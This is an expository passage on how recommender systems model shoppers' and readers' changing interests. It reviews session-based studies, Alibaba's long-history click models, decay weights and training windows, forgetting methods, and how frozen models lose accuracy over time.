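Suppose a shopper buys sun cream in June, as she did last year. In August she gets a pay rise and switches to a more expensive brand of coffee, which doesn't change her category profile. In October she has a baby and buys a pram and nappies, and in November she buys gloves. By December, prams, nappies and gloves all look like new interests. But she may never buy another pram, she will need nappies for two years or more, and she will stop needing gloves in March and want them again next November.

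### The aim of a visit

Jannach, Ludewig and Lerche (2017), in *Session-based Item Recommendation in E-Commerce*, analysed about a year of activity at Zalando, a European online fashion shop. Their main sample was 3,000 frequent customers, each with at least 20 purchases and 40 visits. In an average visit, these customers looked at nine items from only 2.7 of the shop's more than 330 categories, so most of them evidently came for something specific.

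Recommendations worked better when they matched what the customer was looking at. The conversion rate, the share of clicks on recommendations that led to a purchase, was 2.8 per cent for items in the same category and 1.2 per cent for others. The difference was larger for brands, at 4.2 per cent for items of the same brand and 0.95 per cent for others. The brand figure probably reflects both the aim of the visit and lasting taste, because a customer loyal to a brand will both look at its clothes and buy them.

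A shopper's aim can also change completely from one visit to the next, as *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) points out. *Adaptation and Evaluation of Recommendations for Short-term Shopping Goals* (Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac, 2015) tested how many clicks a recommender needs to detect the current aim. The researchers used data from 1,869 Zalando customers with at least ten purchases each and tried to predict what each customer bought in a later visit. They mixed the purchased item with 100 random ones and counted a hit if the recommender ranked it in the top ten.

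The experiment started from three rankings: a personal long-term model, a list of the most popular items, and a random order. It then moved recently viewed items, and items from the same brands and categories, towards the top. The table shows the share of hits when the recommender also had data on what the customer had viewed in the previous two visits.

| Items viewed so far in this visit | Personal long-term model | Most popular items | Random order |
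|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

After ten views it made almost no difference which ranking the recommender had started from.

When the recommender used only five views from the current visit, the personal model scored 0.71 and simple popularity scored 0.64. The personal model was barely better than popularity once the recommender used the previous two visits. Older behaviour therefore helps, but the last two visits supply most of the same information.

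The scores are high partly because the test is easy. Customers nearly always view an item before buying it, so the revealed views often include the item they bought, and random alternatives are easy to rule out.

Relying on recent visits can also make recommendations worse. In a smaller log of about 750 customers of Tmall, a Chinese online marketplace, the long-term model alone scored 0.49 at the start of a visit. Moving items from the previous two visits to the top reduced this to 0.40.

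### Current intent or store-wide trends

Recent data also show what everyone else is buying. In their 2017 study, Jannach and colleagues tested these signals separately by predicting which item a customer would buy in a visit. The hit rate is the share of purchases in which the item bought was among ten suggestions. The first column below shows the hit rate for a long-term model. The second shows it for a method that finds visits similar to the current one and favours items that share features with those the customer has just viewed. The third shows it for the same method with each item's popularity that day added. The last column is calculated from the other three.

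| Customers | Long-term model | Current visit | Current visit and today's popularity | Popularity's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.062 | 0.281 | 0.361 | 27% |
| Regular | 0.152 | 0.257 | 0.359 | 49% |
| Occasional | 0.142 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 20% |

Popularity's share of the gain depends heavily on how well the recommender uses the current visit. If it keeps the long-term model and only favours items with matching features, popularity accounts for 61 to 65 per cent of the gain. Store-wide popularity therefore contributes between a fifth and two-thirds. Even this range is rough, because the researchers always added popularity last, so any information it shares with the current visit counts towards the visit.

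The method based on similar visits may also pick up trends. In *Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms*, Ludewig, Mauro and colleagues (2019) save time by searching only a sample of the most recent visits, such as 1,000. They report that this works well in several domains.

Some trends come from the shop's prices. At Zalando, the conversion rate was 8.12 per cent for discounted items and 0.45 per cent for the rest. Zalando distorted the data to hide its true sales, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the distortion probably doesn't explain all of an eighteenfold difference. A customer who buys a red coat because it is half price may still prefer blue ones.

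### When a purchase ends an interest

Customers often return to something they haven't yet bought. About 10 per cent of Zalando's recommendations were items the customer had already viewed, but these made up 44 per cent of the recommendations that led to a purchase. To remind customers of items they had viewed, Jannach and colleagues got the best results by using the last six visits, since longer histories brought in outdated items. Frequent customers averaged 113 visits a year, so six visits cover about 19 days.

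The same researchers tested whether a purchase ends an interest. After a customer bought something, a filter stopped reminders from that category until the customer viewed the category again. When the recommender had no clicks from the current visit to work with, the filter raised the hit rate from 0.319 to 0.353 with one way of choosing reminders and from 0.210 to 0.293 with another. This is fairly direct evidence that, after buying shoes, people are less likely to want the other shoes they had considered.

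When clicks from the current visit were visible, the filter slightly lowered both hit rates, from 0.588 to 0.561 and from 0.697 to 0.681. Some customers probably do buy twice in the same category, and their clicks show it.

The experiment doesn't measure how long an interest takes to return. Zalando's customers seldom bought exactly the same item again, so its log is of little use for studying products people buy repeatedly, like coffee. A year of Nadia's coffee purchases would contain about ten intervals, enough to estimate her usual interval but not to tell whether it is slowly getting longer.

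### Seasons and changes in life

A one-year log contains each season only once. If Nadia buys gloves in November, the log can't show whether she does so every winter or has just taken up cycling to work. With two years of data, an analyst can compare one November with the next, though a cold winter could still explain any difference.

Jannach and colleagues measured popularity over short periods because seasonal trends are common in fashion, and counting only the current day worked best. Daily counts let a recommender follow a season as it arrives, but they don't separate the effect of the season from that of discounts, or show which customers will return to the same products next year.

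Life changes are harder still to identify. A birth shows up as a sudden change of categories, but so does buying presents for a friend's baby. A higher income may appear only as a shift to more expensive versions of the same products, as with Nadia's coffee. To measure such effects, researchers would need to know when the event happened and compare the customer with similar people who did not experience it, as the Spotify study did for people who moved to another state. The Zalando experiments don't include such a comparison, so they don't show how much a new child or a pay rise changes what people buy.

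### How Alibaba's models represent changing interests

Between 2017 and 2020, the Chinese company Alibaba published three models that predict whether a shopper will click on an advertisement for a product. Together they show how recommenders came to handle several interests at once.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction*, give the example of a young mother who has recently looked at coats, earrings, a tote bag, a leather handbag and a children's coat. If the shop shows her a new handbag, her clicks on bags matter most. Their model, known as DIN, therefore calculates a different representation of the shopper for each advertisement A:

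v(A) = Σ_j a(e_j, v_A) · e_j

Here e_j is the list of numbers for the j-th product she clicked on, v_A is the list for the advertised product, and a small neural network calculates the weight a from the two. Suppose she clicked on a tote bag, with the list (0.9, 0.1), and nappies, with (0.1, 0.9). If the ad is for a handbag, the weights might be 0.8 and 0.1, which gives a weighted sum of (0.73, 0.17). If it is for a pram, the weights for the same clicks might be 0.1 and 0.8, which gives (0.17, 0.73).

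The sum doesn't depend on the order of the clicks, so Nadia's January clicks on running shoes count just as much after she has bought a pair. Zhou and colleagues also tried a recurrent network that read the clicks in order, but it didn't improve the results. They thought this might be because shoppers have several interests at once and jump between them or drop them suddenly.

In a live test in May and June 2017, DIN raised the click rate by up to 10.0 per cent and revenue per thousand advertisements by 3.8 per cent. Part of the gain came from two new training techniques introduced at the same time.

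Alibaba's next model, DIEN, does use the order. *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018) describes a recurrent network that follows the development of the interest relevant to the advertised product. In simplified form, each click updates the network's state h as follows:

h_t = (1 − a_t · u_t) · h_(t−1) + a_t · u_t · c_t

The number u_t determines how much of the old state a click would normally replace, c_t is the proposed new state, and a_t measures how relevant the click is to the advertisement. If u_t is 0.6 and the advertisement is for a handbag, a click on a tote bag with a relevance of 0.9 replaces 54 per cent of the state (0.6 × 0.9). A click on nappies with a relevance of 0.1 replaces only 6 per cent, so it hardly changes the model's estimate of her taste in bags.

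Such models were too slow to read thousands of clicks for every advertisement. *Search-based User Interest Modeling with Lifelong Sequential Behavior Data* (Pi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) solved this with a two-stage model called SIM. It first searches the shopper's history for actions related to the advertised product, which in the simplest version means actions on products in the same category. It then weighs the few hundred it finds, taking into account how long ago each happened. Histories in Alibaba's system contained up to 54,000 actions.

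### What long histories add

Pi and colleagues compared several ways of using older clicks in a public log of about eight million users of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The short history contained the latest 100 clicks, and the long history also included up to 400 earlier ones.

| Use of older clicks | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (DIN) | 0.9214 |
| Plain average of all older clicks | 0.9281 |
| Search for relevant older clicks (SIM) | 0.9416 |
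| Search, with the age of each click | 0.9501 |

Even a plain average of older clicks helped, so they still contained useful information, though on Amazon book reviews the average added only 0.0004. Searching for relevant clicks helped more on both logs, presumably because most of what a person has looked at is unrelated to any one product. Including the clicks' age helped further, so a click's value depends on when it happened, but this doesn't show how quickly that value declines.

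SIM used 180 days of history from Alibaba's advertising log and reached an AUC of 0.6624, compared with 0.6452 for DIEN, which used short histories. The models also differ in design, so the difference can't all be attributed to older clicks. In a live test from 7 January to 7 February 2020, SIM raised the click rate by 7.1 per cent over an earlier long-history model. That month included Chinese New Year and the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, so the gain may not be typical.

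SIM also led to more clicks on products related to older interests. On average, clicks came 13.3 days after the shopper's last action in the same category under SIM, compared with 11.2 days under DIEN. Even with half a year of history available, most of the useful signal apparently came from fairly recent behaviour.

Companies have since used much longer histories. *MUSE* (2025) describes a system for Taobao's advertisements that uses up to 100,000 past actions. The system raised the click rate by 12.6 per cent compared with a version of SIM limited to 5,000, but it also searched the history in a new way, so the extra length alone may not explain the whole gain. *LongRetriever* (2025) selects 50 actions in the relevant category from histories that average more than 20,000.

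Tests that shorten the history and change nothing else in the model are more informative. *User Long-Term Multi-Interest Retrieval Model for Recommendation* (2025) reports that the full model clearly outperformed a version with histories half as long. On a Taobao mini-app, adding the model to the existing recommender raised clicks by 5.54 per cent and orders by 11.01 per cent over three weeks. Those gains measure the effect of the whole model, which also supplied products the old system would have missed, rather than the effect of longer histories alone.

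*KuaFu* (2026) describes a live test that extended shoppers' profiles from one year to two and refreshed them weekly instead of monthly, so any improvement could have come from either change. Outside shopping, *ECHO* (2026) reports a gain of 0.24 to 0.37 per cent in time spent on two versions of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The gain may have been so small because Kuaishou added the model, which handles histories of up to 100,000 actions, to a recommender that already made good use of long histories.

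*ChronicleRec* (2026) argues that long histories reveal stable preferences that a short recent window misses. That could explain these gains, but old clicks could also help because a season has returned, a product has worn out, or the clicks show what kind of person the shopper is. Nadia's clicks on gloves last November might help to predict her clicks this November even if she had no interest in gloves over the summer.

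### Purchases too rare to show a change

Even a very long purchase history contains almost no information about changing taste in products that people seldom buy. Suppose shoppers buy a mattress once every ten years on average. A shopper who buys one exactly every ten years will appear at most once in a four-year log. If purchases instead happen at random at the same average rate, about 6 per cent of shoppers will buy two or more in that time. These shoppers are probably unusual, since many will have moved house or furnished a spare room.

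A longer log helps only if the same customers keep using the shop. In the two Amazon product logs from the first section, the average user was active for less than four years. A shop could compare mattress buyers aged 30 with those aged 40, but they would be different people from different generations. It could also guess at a change in someone's taste in mattresses from changes in their more frequent purchases, such as a move towards expensive coffee, but it would have almost no repeat mattress purchases to check the guess against.

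Even two purchases by the same person don't show why the choice changed. If Nadia buys a firm mattress at 30 and a soft one at 40, her taste may have changed, or she may have developed a bad back, been buying for two people, or found the soft one on sale.

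## How much of the past a model should use

Suppose Nadia's magazine has kept every click for five years. It could train its recommender on the whole log or only on the last few weeks, and published experiments seem to conflict on which is better. On Netflix ratings, Koren got his best predictions when old ratings counted as much as new ones, while other researchers found large gains from discounting or deleting old data. Much of the conflict disappears if we separate learning how items relate to one another from working out what a particular user wants now, because data can be too old for one purpose and still be good for the other.

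### Dropping, discounting and combining

Koren lists three standard responses to drift, taken from a survey of the subject.

- A training window limits training to a recent stretch of the log, such as the last 30 days. Everything inside the window counts equally and everything before it counts for nothing, which suits a sudden change better than a gradual one.
- A decay weight makes each event count for less as it gets older.
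- An ensemble combines several models, for example one per quarter, and relies most on those that have predicted well recently.

A window can cover a fixed period or a fixed number of events. Vinagre and Jorge (2012), in *Forgetting mechanisms for scalable collaborative filtering*, point out that a fixed-period window may contain too little data when a service is quiet.

Koren argued against ensembles for recommenders because users change at different times, so each user would need a separate ensemble. He also argued that a model of a single period can't connect one person's ratings from 2001 with another's from 2005, which collaborative filtering needs to do. He reported no tests of these arguments.

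### One history, two half-lives

The most common decay weight is exponential. An event of age a gets the weight

w(a) = e^(−λa) = 2^(−a/H), with λ = ln(2) / H

where H is the half-life, the age at which an event counts half as much as a new one.

Suppose Nadia clicked on eight science articles 120 days ago and three cookery articles 30 days ago, and the magazine recommends the topic whose clicks have the larger weighted total.

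| Half-life | Science | Cookery | Recommended topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8 × 0.06 = 0.50 | 3 × 0.50 = 1.50 | Cookery |
| 120 days | 8 × 0.50 = 4.00 | 3 × 0.84 = 2.52 | Science |

The two topics tie at a half-life of about 64 days. The length of a training window matters in a similar way, since a 90-day window would remove all the science clicks and a 180-day window would put science ahead by eight to three. These eleven clicks don't show which half-life is right. The magazine has to try several and see which one best predicts what readers click on later.

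Koren tried a power-law decay in one of his models and found it slightly worse than an exponential one. *Time-aware Collaborative Filtering with the Piecewise Decay Function* (2010) reports that its method achieved hit rates 11 to 63 per cent higher than several alternatives, including other decay curves, on the bookmark-sharing site Delicious.

### Opposite results on film ratings

Koren tried a range of exponential decay rates on the Netflix ratings, with both latent factor models and models based on similar films. Predictions improved as he made the decay gentler, and were best with no decay at all. He didn't publish the error at each rate, so a mild decay may have been only slightly less accurate than none.

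Ding and Li (2005), in *Time Weight Collaborative Filtering*, had reached the opposite conclusion four years earlier. Their method predicts a user's rating of a film as a weighted average of that user's ratings of similar films. Each rating's weight is the similarity of the two films multiplied by a factor that decreases as the rating ages, at a rate chosen for each user and each group of similar films. With 200 training users from a MovieLens sample, decay reduced the average error in predicting each user's newest rating from 0.8508 to 0.7889 stars, or 7 per cent. With 30 training users, the reduction was only 0.1 per cent.

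Ding and Li also tried giving every user the same decay rate. Their time parameter is the age at which a rating keeps 37 per cent of its weight, rather than the 50 per cent that defines a half-life. Converted to half-lives, their range runs from about 7 to 139 days. The longest half-life gave the lowest error with 30 training users, and the shortest did with 200. Adding training users can't make tastes change faster, so the best half-life is a poor measure of how fast tastes change. The music half-lives discussed earlier have the same weakness.

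The MovieLens sample comes from the collection of a million ratings, in which users typically entered one rating straight after another. If all of a user's ratings are equally old, the decay weights cancel out of the average. The improvement must therefore come from users who returned on other days, and the experiment had too few users to give much confidence in it.

A more basic reason the two results don't contradict each other is that the methods discounted old ratings at different stages. Ding and Li calculated the similarities between films from all ratings, weighted equally, and applied decay only when using a person's own ratings to make a prediction. Koren's failed experiments discounted old ratings during training, which also weakened what the model could learn about films.

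### Deleting ratings or shrinking a user's profile

*Forgetting Techniques for Stream-based Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems* (Matuszyk, Vinagre and colleagues) compares eleven ways of forgetting on eight datasets. It uses a latent factor model that processes events in chronological order, predicting each one before updating the list of numbers that represents the user. The score is the share of tests in which the model ranks the right item in the top ten from a mix of that item and 1,000 random ones.

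Some methods delete a user's older events. Others keep every event but multiply the user's list of numbers by a number slightly below 1 whenever a new event arrives, so that the influence of earlier events fades. The most successful method of this kind shrinks a user's list more if it has been changing a lot. Another method shrinks the lists for items that few people have rated, rather than the lists for users.

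The table gives results for five of the datasets. Palco Principal is a Portuguese-language music community. The numbers of events per user were calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Log | Events per user | No forgetting | Keep only each user's last few events | Shrink users' lists | Shrink rare items' lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm plays | 3,006 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.025 |
| Palco Principal plays | 70 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.127 | 0.061 |
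| Palco Principal playlists | 11 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Netflix ratings (sample) | 215 | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| MovieLens ratings | 166 | 0.102 | 0.107 | 0.124 | 0.141 |

On Netflix, deleting old ratings lowered the score, as Koren would have expected. Keeping a full year of ratings did no better than keeping each user's last five, but shortening users' lists raised the score by about a fifth.

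*Forgetting Methods for Incremental Matrix Factorization*, an earlier paper from the same line of research, concludes that gains from forgetting prove that users' preferences drift, which is a stronger conclusion than the table supports. Shrinking the lists of rare items doesn't depend on the age of a rating, yet it helped almost as much as the best method for users on Netflix, and more on MovieLens. Shrinking keeps the numbers small, much as the penalty on large values does in ordinary training, so it may help just by stopping the model from adjusting too much to a few events.

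The model without forgetting was also a weak baseline, because it learned its item lists from the first fifth of the data and never updated them. Some of the gains from forgetting may therefore come from making up for outdated items.

### Hours for news, weeks or months for shops

The clearest evidence about training windows is in Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals's *Are We Forgetting Something?* (2022). They used logs from three online shops and two news sites, with the same cut-off date for all users, and tuned the length of the training window as a setting. In each test, a recommender had to predict the last item a user viewed. The score depends on that item's rank, with 100 for first place, 50 for third and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

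The table shows four versions of a simple method that recommends items similar to those the user has viewed. One version uses all the training data and treats all of a user's past views equally. The other three discount the user's older views as Ding and Li did, shorten the training window, or do both. The window lengths shown are for the version that changes only the window.

| Log | Best window | All data, no decay | Decay in user's history | Best window only | Both |
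|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIL (shop) | 37 days | 6.42 | 8.50 | 6.43 | 8.51 |
| Yoochoose (shop) | 10 days | 16.50 | 17.10 | 17.84 | 18.52 |
| CosmeticsShop | 99 days | 4.89 | 6.44 | 4.90 | 6.43 |
| NEWS (news site) | 2 hours | 1.27 | 1.49 | 4.91 | 5.76 |
| Adressa (news site) | 5 hours | 0.44 | 0.60 | 5.40 | 6.44 |

At two of the shops, shortening the window made almost no difference, but discounting each user's older views raised the score by about a third. Old data evidently still showed which products belong together, even when it no longer showed what a given shopper was looking for. The film ratings follow the same pattern, but among shoppers it may reflect a new purpose for the visit more than a change in taste.

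The window mattered far more on the news sites, multiplying the score by about four on one site and twelve on the other. For a plain list of the most popular articles on Adressa, a one-hour window raised the score from 0.37 to 12.57. These gains are almost no evidence of how quickly readers' tastes change, because the news logs covered only seven days and the recommender could still use each reader's full history when making a prediction. The older data was of little use for prediction because it was full of articles that people had stopped reading.

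Two live tests on news sites support the result for popularity lists. On one site, shortening the window from three hours to one raised the click rate on the recommendation box by 7 per cent over three days. On another, over two weeks, a two-hour window brought 7 to 8 per cent more clicks than windows of six or ten hours.

Tuning the window doesn't always help. GRU4Rec, a recurrent network, got worse on both news sites and at CosmeticsShop, where its score fell from 3.30 to 2.93. Verachtert and colleagues suggest that it trained too slowly for them to try enough settings. They also tested on only one period per log, so the exact window lengths may not carry over to another month.

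The choice of window can reverse the ranking of methods. On the news sites, methods that took time or order into account did best when trained on all the data, but simpler methods overtook them after the window was tuned. Some of the apparent advantage of a sophisticated model may therefore come from comparing it with a simple one trained on stale data.

### Other possible explanations

The difference between star ratings and clicks could also explain why Koren's result differs from the others. Matuszyk and colleagues used one MovieLens collection twice, once with all its ratings and once with only the five-star ratings, treated as likes. The best forgetting method improved the score by 38 per cent with all the ratings and 27 per cent with likes only, so forgetting can help with star ratings too. The comparison is rough because the likes-only version had less than a quarter as many events.

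Koren's explanation was that there is little data on each user, so every discarded rating is a significant loss. The three music logs fit this explanation fairly well. Shrinking users' lists improved the score by 27 per cent in the log with 11 events per user, by 79 per cent in the one with 70, and more than fourfold in the one with about 3,000. But scarcity can't be the only reason to keep old events, because deleting them didn't help even on Last.fm, where users had thousands of plays each, though that sample contained only 164 people.

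Koren's result probably doesn't depend on how the model was tested. Koren's training data included later ratings by other people, which could have hidden some of the harm that old data does. But Matuszyk and colleagues processed their Netflix sample strictly in time order and still got a lower score after deleting old ratings.

How quickly the catalogue changes best explains the results. News articles lose most of their readers within days, so data about them soon becomes useless for training. But two films that appealed to the same people in 2001 probably still did in 2005.

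### How Koren kept old ratings and let them fade

Koren's second model, the one based on similar films, learns two weights for each pair of films, w_ij and c_ij, which describe how a rating of film j should affect the prediction for film i. The full rule is

r_ui(t) = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + (1/√n_u) · Σ_j e^(−β_u · |t − t_j|) · ( (r_uj − b_uj) · w_ij + c_ij )

The first three terms are the general levels from timeSVD++, and n_u is again the number of films the user has rated. The term r_uj − b_uj is how far the user's rating of film j was above or below the prediction from the general levels alone. The weight c_ij applies regardless of the rating the user gave. The exponential is a decay weight with a separate rate β_u for each user. It depends on the time between two of the user's ratings, |t − t_j|, rather than on how old the ratings are today.

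Suppose Nadia rated two spy films a week apart in 2000, and her β is 0.002 per day, which implies a half-life of about 347 days. When the model learns to predict one of these ratings from the other, the link between them has a strength of 0.99, so the model learns a good deal from the pair about how the two films relate. When the model predicts her rating of a film in 2005, the link to a rating from 2000 has a strength of 0.03. Her taste may have changed by then, and the old rating hardly affects the prediction.

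Ordinary decay would spoil the first of these steps. If the model discounted errors on old ratings during training, an error on a rating from 2000 would count only 3 per cent as much as an error on a new one. The model would learn almost nothing from the two spy films, even though the relation between them is just as useful as before. Koren therefore gave equal weight to errors on all past ratings. Ding and Li also kept old ratings when they compared films, but their similarities don't account for the time between ratings. Two films that a person rated five years apart count as much as two rated on the same evening, although her taste may have changed in between.

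The drop in error from 0.9002 to 0.8885 came from fading links and changing general levels together. As with timeSVD++, Koren doesn't separate the two effects, so the links may account for only a small part of the drop.

The Goodreads experiment from the first section offers some further support for learning from different periods together. Lavoura and colleagues also tested how well their models predicted books held back from 2013. Adding the 2014 reviews to the training data raised the share of hits by 0.038 for the neighbourhood method and 0.008 for a neural model, and lowered it by 0.011 for a factor model. The extra year did little harm and sometimes helped, even though the researchers had disguised half of the 2014 books as new ones. But this test used later data to predict earlier choices, so it can't show how useful old data is for predicting later choices.

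### Selecting by relevance instead of age

Several recent systems keep or remove old actions by relevance. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) describes a recommender based on a large language model. A smaller model scores each of a user's past actions for relevance to their preferences, and the system removes those with the lowest scores. It can therefore keep a ten-year-old purchase but remove a present bought for a friend last month. Alibaba's search through very long shopping histories, described in the previous section, follows a similar principle.

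An action's age can still be one useful signal among several. *TFPS* (2026) argues that the order of a user's actions isn't enough, because a model given only the order may treat a few actions spread over years as recent interests. In a test in *ClawRec* (2026), removing the system's forgetting mechanism let old needs interfere with the user's current task and made recommendations less accurate.

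Another option is to compress the past. *Recurrent Preference Memory for Efficient Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that a model using a compact summary of a user's history reached 107 per cent of the accuracy of one that read the full history, with 8 per cent of the delay. Compression can apparently keep everything useful, and may even remove some noise.

*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025) uses 11 algorithms and five datasets to examine the common practice of leaving out less active users and items. On average, the modern algorithms did no better as the pruning became stricter. This pruning makes a dataset smaller but not necessarily more recent, so such experiments can't show whether old data is harmful.

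Old data adds running time even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. At Yoochoose, a shorter window cut the running time of one method from 953 to 94 seconds and slightly improved its accuracy, though it also reduced the share of the catalogue it recommended from 86 to 65 per cent. Users' privacy is another reason to keep less data. Larson, Zito and colleagues propose that if two recommenders work equally well, the one that needs less data about its users is better. By that standard, a shop that gains nothing from clicks more than three months old should stop training on them.

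## How quickly an unchanged model loses accuracy

A model stops learning when training ends, but readers, articles and events keep changing. To measure how this affects accuracy, researchers train a model on data up to a certain date, keep its parameters fixed, and test it on each later day or week. A graph of its accuracy against the time since training is called a staleness curve.

### A week of ad clicks at Facebook

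*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) contains one of the best-known curves showing how a model loses accuracy as it ages. The researchers trained two models on one day of advertising data and tested them on each of the next six days. One model used boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many short chains of yes-or-no questions. The other fed the output of such trees into logistic regression, a simple formula for estimating probabilities.

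They measured the error by normalized entropy:

NE = [ −(1/N) · Σ_i ( y_i · ln p_i + (1 − y_i) · ln(1 − p_i) ) ] / [ −( p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) ) ]

Here N is the number of times the site showed an ad, y_i is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, p_i is the predicted probability of a click, and p is the average click rate. The numerator is the average log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident predictions that are wrong. The denominator is the same penalty for always predicting p. A value of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting p, and lower values are better.

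Both models got worse as the gap between training and testing grew. Training daily instead of weekly would reduce normalized entropy by about 1 per cent.

A 1 per cent increase in normalized entropy is a bigger loss than it sounds, because individual clicks are mostly down to chance. Suppose Nadia's magazine shows equal numbers of travel and insurance ads, and readers click on 9 per cent of the travel ads and 1 per cent of the insurance ads. Even a model that knows both rates exactly has a normalized entropy of 0.90, only 0.10 better than predicting the average rate of 5 per cent for every ad. A 1 per cent increase would cancel about a tenth of that improvement.

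### Some days are harder to predict

Three months later, the click rates at Nadia's magazine are 7 per cent for travel and 3 per cent for insurance. The frozen model still predicts 9 and 1 per cent, and its normalized entropy has risen to 1.02, so predicting 5 per cent for every ad would now be more accurate. But a model retrained on the new rates would reach only 0.98, because the two click rates are now closer together and knowing an ad's type helps less. Retraining could avoid only 0.040 of the total increase of 0.115, so attributing the whole increase to the model's age would overestimate the effect of age almost threefold.

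A staleness curve therefore needs a control, which is a second model retrained on schedule and tested on the same days. The loss due to the frozen model's age on day t is

loss(t) = S(retrained, t) − S(frozen, t)

where S is any accuracy score for which higher is better. Lavoura and colleagues call this difference plasticity, since it also shows how well an algorithm adapts when it gets new data. The Facebook experiment had no such control for each test day. Normalized entropy does adjust for changes in the average click rate, but in the magazine example the average stayed at 5 per cent and the curve was still misleading.

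Without a control, even the direction of the change can depend on the measure. *SAGE-PAIR* (2026) reports a test of three frozen copies of a model on data from 27 and 28 May. A version of AUC fell by 0.0064 between the two days, which suggests that the models had aged. But NDCG@10, which gives more credit for placing the right items nearer the top of a list of ten, rose by 0.0028. The paper attributes the rise to changes in which items were to be ranked and how often people clicked.

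A retrained control usually has more training data as well as newer data, so the accuracy gap between it and the unchanged model can overstate the benefit of newer data. Training both models on windows of the same length would fix this, but few of the experiments below do so.

### Ten days without retraining

In 2019, Ludewig and colleagues compared session-based recommenders, which predict the next item from what someone has done in the current visit. They trained each method on two months of data, then tested it unchanged on the following ten days. As a control, they also ran a version retrained daily, adding each day's data to the training set after testing on it.

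On Diginetica, the shopping log from the first section, not retraining the model lowered the hit rate by 2 to 8 per cent, depending on the method. On NOWP, a log of songs that people posted about on Twitter, it lowered the hit rate by 18 to 50 per cent. These are averages over the ten days. The retrained and frozen models are identical on the first day, and the frozen one is nine days behind by the tenth, so the loss at the end was probably larger than the average.

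The researchers suggest that music trends in this log are short-lived. But the log is small, with about 240 listening sessions a day and fewer than four plays per track over three months. When a song appears only three times in the training data, one more day of data can change the model's predictions a lot even if nobody's taste has changed.

Two very simple methods count how often two songs occur in the same session, and one of them also takes the songs' order into account. Both were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right song is first in the list, 1/2 when it is second and so on. Without retraining, the score fell by 34 per cent for the method that ignored order and by 70 per cent for the one that used it. Listeners may have been repeating the same sequences of songs on consecutive days. If Nadia plays an album on Monday and again on Tuesday, a model retrained on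 Monday night has learned the running order, but an unchanged one hasn't. Retraining would then help because people repeat themselves, rather than because their tastes change.

Ludewig and colleagues tested only on items that appeared in the original training data. On a live service, a frozen model would also miss every song released after it was trained, so it would lose more accuracy overall.

The loss also varied a lot between methods on the same data. A simple method that looks for similar past sessions lost 1.9 per cent of its hits on Diginetica and 23 per cent on NOWP. The neural model NARM lost 1.8 per cent on Diginetica and 35 per cent on NOWP. A staleness curve therefore describes one model on one log, and can't be used as a general measure of how fast shoppers' or listeners' tastes change.

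### What old models still predict

Over longer periods, old models get worse but remain useful. In *Retraining A Graph-based Recommender with Interests Disentanglement*, Ji, Sun and Zhang (2023) tested two recommenders, LightGCN and NGCF, that treat a log as a network linking each user to every item that user has chosen. The list of numbers that represents a user depends partly on the items they are linked to and on the other people linked to those items. The researchers trained both models once and tested them over six later periods, each lasting a month for Amazon books and half a year for Amazon electronics and the review site Yelp.

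Recall@20, the share of a user's later choices that appeared among 20 recommendations, declined on all three logs but never reached zero. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that users' preferences and items' characteristics may be fairly stable. This is weak evidence for stable taste, because a non-personalised list of items that stay popular for years would also score above zero. The longer time scale is also uncertain, because the paper gives two years of data for Amazon electronics and three for Yelp, too little for six half-year test periods after the training data.

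*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports exact figures for a longer period, from an experiment at Spotify on a sample of about 10,000 users and 10 million songs and podcasts from 2015 to 2025. The researchers trained HSTU, a model related to the transformer, on all the data from before 1 January 2022 and tested it on later listening. The scores below are relative to the model's initial score.

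| Test period after training | NDCG@10 | Hit rate in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 1 month | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| 1 year | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| 3 years | 0.691 | 0.630 |

The loss was fastest at the beginning. The model kept 88 per cent of its initial NDCG after a year, but would have kept only 36 per cent if it had gone on losing 8 per cent a month, so no single half-life fits the decline. One plausible reason is that current hits and new releases go out of date quickly, while most of what the model has learned about older music remains true. The longer test periods may include the earlier ones. In that case the one-year score is an average over the whole year, and accuracy at the end of the year would have been lower than that average.

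These scores come from the frozen model alone, so some of the fall may have occurred because listening itself became less predictable. A separate part of the experiment has a control, and it shows that at least some of the loss was due to the model's age. Continuing to train the model on a random fifth of the new data recovered 38 per cent of the gap between the frozen and the fully retrained model after one year and 42 per cent after three. Training on a more carefully selected fifth recovered 72 and 78 per cent.

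### A frozen user or a frozen way of reading her

When a model's parameters are frozen, its representation of its users may or may not be frozen too. Suppose a magazine trains two models on 1 March and never updates them. At the time, Nadia, one of its readers, reads mostly about astronomy. In April she has a baby, and eight of her next ten clicks are on articles about infant sleep.

The first model stores a fixed list of numbers for each reader. Nadia's is (0.9, 0.1), where the first number stands for astronomy and the second for babies. An article about telescopes has the list (0.9, 0.1) and one about infant sleep has (0.1, 0.9). The telescope article scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for her, and the sleep article scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. These scores stay the same however many articles about babies she reads.

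The second model stores numbers only for articles and computes Nadia's list from her last ten clicks. Suppose, for simplicity, that it averages the numbers for those ten articles. Eight articles about sleep and two about telescopes give (0.26, 0.74). The telescope article now scores 0.31 and the sleep article 0.69, so the model recommends articles about infant sleep even though its parameters haven't changed since March.

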